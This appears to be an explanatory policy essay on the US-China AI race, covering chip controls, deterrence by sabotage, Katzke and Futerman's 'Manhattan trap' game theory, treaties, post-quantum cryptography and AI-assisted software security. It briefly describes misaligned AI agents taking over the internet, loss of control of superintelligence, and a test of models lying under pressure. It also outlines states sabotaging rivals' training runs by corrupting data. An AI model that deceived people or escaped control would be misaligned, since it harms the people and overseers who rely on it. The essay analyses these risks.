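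The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. That limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed in data centres. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

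Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is particularly exposed because it rents most of its computing power abroad. It has released a major model about every six months. A person with knowledge of the company told reporters that it expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which could delay its next flagship until about mid-2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which reports this estimate, also says Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The estimate comes from one unnamed source and assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen.

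Even if Moonshot takes twice as long, China as a whole may lose less time, because the country's best model comes from whichever developer is ahead. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Triolo expects to learn in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs with performance close to that of the leading Western developers.

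It will also be hard to tell how much of any delay the rule caused. Z.AI was already behind schedule with its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation has a quicker effect than cutting off computing power, because it disrupts the later stages of training. Losing computing power does more harm to the huge initial training runs that new flagships need.

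Earlier controls had mixed results. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were still training excellent models but lacked the chips to serve their customers. Moonshot, for example, apologised for how slow Kimi K2 was. Publishing the weights helped, because companies abroad could run the models on their own chips. So the controls may have given Chinese developers another reason to release weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are published.

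In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips improperly and copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot has said that the improvements came from its own design. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor, who argued that governments can't stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences. Supporters of the controls can reply that the controls only need to delay rivals. This is reasonable if the United States uses the extra time for safety, but Trump's remarks suggest that the country would use it to get further ahead.

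The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency behind it had advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

Controls can make cooperation harder too. Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state-backed newspaper called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Beijing has an interest in saying so, but Amodei does propose to restrict China's access to chips while asking Beijing to help slow AI down.

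### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because everyone else would be at the rival's mercy if it kept control of the system and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

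A government could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then bribe or blackmail an insider to corrupt the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power station and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building the data centre underground would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

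They consider this the default situation, which needs no treaty. To maintain it, they say, governments should make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Governments should also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. At best, the result would be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

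The plan to deter rivals works only if governments can see how far a rival has got and know what would provoke an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed changes that he thinks the plan needs in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites him and the political scientist Michael Mazarr for views that differ from the original plan.

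A natural place to draw the line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, which they distinguish from AI only assisting human researchers. But there may be no particular day on which AI goes from assisting people to working without them. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of the shorter research tasks they get, and the share has been rising month by month. A data centre would also look the same from outside before and after the change.

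Even good intelligence could then produce many false alarms. Suppose that one rival project in twenty has crossed the line, and that spies detect 80 per cent of those but wrongly report 10 per cent of the others. About 70 per cent of their alarms would be false. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that spoiling a training run does far less harm than a nuclear strike, so governments can tolerate some mistakes. But a developer might mistake secret sabotage for an ordinary software fault, and then it would deter nobody. Open sabotage is easier to recognise but invites retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

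Alexandr Wang, one of the three authors, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, a stalemate would be useful mainly because it would give people time to find something better.

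### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of those who support racing, which are that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They describe three dangers that follow.

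The first danger is war. If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has a reason to attack it before it succeeds. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but people would notice the construction, the electricity use and the missing scientists. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

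The country could also lose control of its superintelligence. To defeat every army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of it might use it against their own country's democracy. If each danger had a 20 per cent chance of ruining the project, a racing country would have only about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding all three (0.8^3).

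Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back:

if we hold back: 10q

if we race: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even poor verification might be enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, each country would race whatever the other did. People who favour racing would dispute the 2, because they believe that being the only country with superintelligence is worth a great deal.

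Another example in the paper sets a much higher standard for stopping. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which the United States considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if the chance of China building one fell below 10 per cent. By this point the United States has already avoided war, so one of the main reasons to hold back is gone. Restraint would probably be easier to agree on before either country gets this close to superintelligence.

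The racing calculation at the start of this section also shows when the trap exists. If each country that races adds ten points of risk, racing is worthwhile when v is below about 0.52, whether or not the rival races. When v is 0.3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and expect 0.455 each, although both would get 0.585 if neither did. If instead the first country to race raises the risk from 10 to 30 per cent and a second adds only another 5 points, racing alone is worthwhile only if v is below 0.17, while joining a race is worthwhile if v is below 0.70. Between those values, each country holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. A single project that could start a war fits this second pattern, so Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is plausible if they are right about war.

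No such war has happened so far. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and China responded by negotiating. Chinese leaders may doubt that the American lead is decisive or expect to close a gap of a few months. In either case, the assumptions behind the trap don't fully hold yet, which also weakens the military case for racing.

The argument is a weaker answer to people who want a gradual economic lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that such an advantage would spread to other countries or provoke them to act before it became decisive. In RAND's simulations, however, followers who responded late rarely stopped a leader whose technology improved itself.

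### Agreeing to slow down

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

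Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise without exposing its other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research that found arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology isn't yet part of everyday life. They accept that AI in general meets neither condition. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and they expect that nobody would yet depend on it. Satellites could detect construction, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring features in the chips could provide the rest of the evidence.

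That was more convincing in December 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and also use them to build the next ones, so a forbidden project could look much like ordinary product development. Inspectors could still count chips, though Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this would become less useful if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

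Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they can check how models are trained as well as how the finished models behave. Anthropic has begun doing this. Next, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The last step is an agreement with China. Evaluators could see much that satellites can't, but American and Chinese officials would each have to let the other side's inspectors, or someone both trust, into their most valuable companies.

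Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
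- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the letter warned AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute will propose technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at their summit on 27–28 November 2027.

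The four guardrails don't limit the speed of AI development or cap training, so the compact might make development safer without slowing it. The compact may also come late. In September 2026, Amodei estimated that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which is before the summit. Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

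American support is doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and in November he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The G20 already has one AI agreement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), but it is about productivity and growth.

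The United States and China have made some progress on their own. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. They also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After a further meeting in November, the US treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in writing. None of these steps slows AI development, but if an American training run failed and officials suspected Chinese sabotage, a direct channel would give both governments a chance to find out what happened before either retaliated.

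### Who wins, and what limits them

The racing calculation gives "our" success a value of 1, but the winner might be a government, a company or a few people inside one. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to defeat China could also stage a coup at home. In the calculation, racing is better if the value of a rival's success divided by the value of our own is below 0.52. If a rival's success is worth 0.4 and ours is worth 1, the ratio is 0.4 and racing is better. If the danger of a coup lowers the value of our success to 0.7 while the rival's stays at 0.4, the ratio rises to 0.57 and racing is worse.

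In a democracy, a government project would answer to elected politicians, but in a race it would probably be secret, so legislators and courts would find it hard to supervise. A company answers mainly to its owners. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves, pointing out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also asks for laws, so the two disagree mainly about how far to trust companies such as Anthropic.

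Having several winners would make it harder for any one to dominate, and Hendrycks and colleagues prefer that outcome. But each additional competitor usually adds pressure to cut corners, as in Armstrong's model. A single international project would avoid both problems if its members could share control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that idea to the Baruch Plan and note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

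The White House accord of September 2026 shows what limits American companies currently accept, which include voluntary audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

A company that gains a decisive advantage might no longer have to obey its board or the courts, so any limits on it would have to be in place beforehand. Governments could require that no single person can command the system, or that several independent bodies have AI of similar strength. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that anyone could work out how to build and check such a system during a race.

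## Developing protective technology first

Protective technology depends much less on how a rival responds than racing, sabotage or treaties do, because a country that develops a better vaccine is safer whether or not anybody else cooperates. It also meets less political resistance, since researchers fight cuts to their funding but welcome new money. People who want to put Bostrom's differential technological development into practice therefore tend to look first for protective technologies they can speed up.

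### Three ways to reduce a risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's principle into a method for people who fund or regulate research. They begin with a technology that increases some risk, then look for safety, defensive and substitute technologies that would reduce it. The definitions and energy and car examples below come from Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter based partly on the paper. The last column applies them to DNA printers:

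| Type | How it reduces the risk | Example | For a DNA printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Equipment that captures a power station's carbon | Screening software inside the printer |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags | Vaccines and air filters |
| Substitute technology | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | A mail-order service that checks every order |

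All three are worth considering because they fail in different ways. Screening software works only if the printer's owner leaves it switched on. In the 1960s the United States began putting code locks on its nuclear weapons, but the armed forces resented them, and the code may have been all zeros. Vaccines and air filters don't need the owner's cooperation, so they also protect against somebody who wants to do harm. A substitute works only if people choose it, so it usually has to be cheap.

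Solar power became cheap partly because people kept paying for it while it was expensive, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 per cent each time total sales doubled. Sandbrink and colleagues treat low-emission energy as evidence that people can reduce a risk by changing when technologies arrive. But their general conclusion in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, is only that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing.

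### Money, publication and access

Grants are the simplest tool, and they have an advantage over bans because a protective project needs only one willing funder, while a ban fails if one group ignores it. Suppose five funders each independently have an even chance of recognising a good project. The chance that it goes ahead is 97 per cent (1 − 0.5^5) if any one of them can pay for it, compared with 3 per cent if all five have to agree.

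Prizes and promises to buy are useful when a funder can describe success but doesn't know who will achieve it. For example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to build factories.

A funder or journal can also delay publication of a dangerous result until a protection is ready. Szilard's experience with fission and carbon suggests that this works best for results that other laboratories would struggle to find on their own. With staged access, a developer gives a powerful tool to people who will use it for protection before offering it to everyone else.

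Sandberg expects a technical solution to work best when it acts directly on the problem, when people can agree on whether it has worked, and when it improves an existing tool. Air filters meet all three conditions, while a program to make politicians wiser, however valuable, would meet none.

### Buterin's case for defence

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a political reason to favour defence. He argued that where defence is easier than attack, people can live safely without a powerful protector who might turn on them. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent and govern itself locally. He called his programme d/acc, which can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic acceleration. It includes air filters, open-source vaccines, secure software and tools that help people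 judge what they read online.

Buterin is wary of any defence that gives one government or company control over everybody else, so he would probably reject much of the surveillance that Bostrom recommended in 2002.

Buterin's programme is weakest against superintelligence, because it is hard to name the equivalent of an air filter that would protect people from it. In 2025 he conceded that defences might not be ready if such AI arrived within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This pause would help only if people used it to build the missing defences.

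Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up particular uses of AI, including tools that help people work out what is true or reach agreements, and automated AI safety research. A charity could collect training data for such a tool or pay for its computing power. This might bring the tool forward by only a few months, but if AI produces years of progress in a single year, those months could determine whether the tool is ready in time.

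### Replacing codes before quantum computers can break them

Sandberg's clearest example of a protection arriving first is new encryption. Much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but cryptographers have designed replacement codes, called post-quantum cryptography, that run on ordinary computers and should resist it.

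The new codes have to be in use well before the quantum computer arrives, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to the new codes, and z the years until somebody has a code-breaking quantum computer. Some data are exposed if:

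x + y > z

Suppose that messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), switching to new encryption takes 8 years (y), and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years (z). A message sent just before the switch is complete, in year 8, has to stay secret until year 18. Spies can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 years. Messages sent before year 2 are safe, because they no longer need to be secret when the computer arrives. If an organisation could switch in two years, none of its messages would be exposed.

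Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent to replace. A spy gains little by storing them, so x is effectively 0 for most signatures, and the switch only has to be complete by year 12.

The US standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition for new codes in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for signatures. The slow process gave researchers time to attack the candidates. In 2022, two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. If companies had rushed to install SIKE, even ordinary computers could have broken their encryption.

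As of late 2026, these standards are more than two years old, and most of the remaining work is installing them. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of its traffic from human visitors used post-quantum encryption. That change was fairly easy because a few browser makers and network companies could make it for everyone else. Replacing signatures takes much longer, as does replacing old equipment in banks, factories and hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to move their most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035, and NIST's draft timetable would end the use of the old codes after 2035.

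Mosca's inequality implies that somebody who uses the old codes until 2035 for data that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has a quantum computer that can break those codes before 2045. That is less certain than it once seemed, because such a computer may not need to be as large as researchers thought. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million quantum bits, and in 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million.

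Cryptographers had unusually good conditions for developing the defence first. They had thirty years' warning before the first post-quantum encryption standards, they could develop the new encryption without building a quantum computer able to break the old kind, and hardly anybody disputed that the new encryption was protective. Even so, installing it everywhere may take another decade.

### Giving defenders AI first

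Software owners have much less time to prepare for AI that finds security flaws. The same model can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it, so it matters a great deal who uses it first. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries, the shared code that many programs use (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

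Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and could also write programs that exploit such flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to the model so that they could secure important software. They and Anthropic have since found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

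That figure counts flaws found, which is a poor measure of safety, because nobody is safer until a programmer writes a fix and owners install it. The exposure follows a sum much like Mosca's:

exposure = time to write the fix + time to install it − defenders' head start

Suppose defenders have a six-month head start (roughly Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities) and need two months to write a fix. An owner who installs the fix within four months of its release is never exposed, but one who takes a year is exposed for eight months.

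A head start is worth most if attackers later use similar models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders and attackers each find 60. If they find the same 60, defenders can fix everything that the attackers would have found. If each side finds 60 at random, the attackers will find about 24 that the defenders missed.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, shows how hard it can be to use such a head start. In 2024 one of the project's developers noticed signs of a fault in how PHP handles running out of memory. The work stalled because nobody had shown how to attack the fault and every proposed repair had drawbacks, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the fault to run programs on other people's servers.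 OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

Calif had used AI to help. Researchers at Wiz, who found another way to attack PHP, said frontier AI had made it far easier to turn the old flaw into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). But AI also led to the repair, because developers made it their top priority only after somebody demonstrated an attack. Two groups reported the flaw on the same day, so criminals with similar tools might soon have found it too.

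The project planned to release its fixes on 22 October, about ten weeks after the first report. It gave them early to companies that distribute PHP, so that users everywhere could update at once. Then word leaked. This timeline combines the PHP Foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with the traffic records of a network company in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*:

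| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the fixes |
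| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes to everyone |

Attackers could now study Chainguard's software to work out what the fixes changed. According to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but told Politico that he had gone ahead because attackers were already using the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, but the PHP Foundation's director said there had been no reports of exploitation before the fix. Both could be right if the early attempts failed. If Lorenc acted deliberately, it was a case of the unilateralist's curse, because several companies held the fixes and any one of them could end the secrecy.

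Britain's cyber agency told organisations to consider disconnecting systems they couldn't fix, and the Metropolitan Police and the Dutch government took some websites offline. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated, since real servers are harder to attack than the machines in a demonstration.

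The successful attacks were still serious. By 30 October, attackers had taken control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls, but no WordPress sites (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). Other attackers broke into Check Point's security gateways and deployed software that destroys data (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks*). In mid-November, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fixes (Cybernews, 2026, *PHP won’t let admins catch a break*).

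Ten weeks was enough time to write the fixes but far too little to get them installed everywhere, partly because nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer supported. Another reason is a lack of money. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Since July they had also dealt with more than 100 flaw reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Millions of businesses use PHP without paying for it, so funding its maintainers may be among the cheapest protections available.

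On 19 November the PHP project fixed another 18 flaws, including a critical one that the company Depthfirst had found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*.

### Proving that software is safe

People who search for flaws can't be sure they have found them all. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, and the finished proof gives an attacker nothing to exploit. A proof therefore favours defence more clearly than a search for flaws does.

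Programmers have seldom used such proofs because they take so long to write. Proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, works as intended took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected that proofs would take much less work with AI. He argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

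In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, announced results for 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Claude started with existing tests that feed a library large numbers of inputs, and turned each test into an exact mathematical statement. It then wrote proofs that, under stated conditions, no crash would occur at 239 entry points, the places where a program hands data to a library. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the software and wrote a proof for the new version. Ordinary tests had missed one bug in an image decoder because it appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

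The proofs cover only programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time, on one type of chip, in a simplified model of Linux. They also cover only the properties that Anthropic chose, and a program that never crashes can still send a password to the wrong person. Even when a proved version exists, people may not adopt it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this among the main obstacles, and the case of PHP suggests it is a large one, since many servers still run a version first released in 2015.

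### How protection can backfire

AI that finds flaws is one of many advances that can serve both attack and defence. Nielsen gives the example of nuclear missiles that can survive an enemy's first strike. They can destroy another country, but they also discourage anyone from striking first. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, but they might also help companies manipulate people.

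Funders can partly avoid this problem by choosing who gets a technology and when. A model that finds software flaws may help attackers and defenders equally, but giving it to software owners six months early favours defence. This stops working once anybody can download an equally good model. Nielsen also objects that developing protective technology first assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to technologists. A law about who may buy a DNA printer might protect people better than another year of work on screening software.

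AI safety research can also speed up AI. Researchers began training models on human ratings of their answers partly to make them safer, and the technique later made chatbots useful enough to sell. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues checked whether safety tests also measure general capability. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests into a single capability score, then compared it with the models' results on each safety test. Many safety tests closely tracked the capability score, including one of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

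MASK (2025), a later test by some of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from knowledge. It compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Better tests like this can help funders choose research that improves safety without just improving capability. Research that improves both may still be worthwhile. For example, if a project brings safety work forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by two, safety work gains four months on dangerous AI.

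Better protection may encourage people to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives it saved. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

AI companies may respond to added safety more strongly than drivers do, because they are racing one another. If safety research halves the danger from each new model and companies then release twice as many, the total danger stays about the same. In Gan's model, companies offset some of the added safety by going faster, and a shared speed limit prevented this. Protective research and limits on speed may therefore work better together than alone.

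People have also badly misjudged which inventions would protect them. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

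Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. AI now spreads within months and has thousands of uses, so mistakes in predicting its effects are likely. Funders can limit the harm from those mistakes by favouring protections against many different threats. Air filters would still be useful if the next epidemic came from nature, and up-to-date software would still help if the next attacker didn't use AI.
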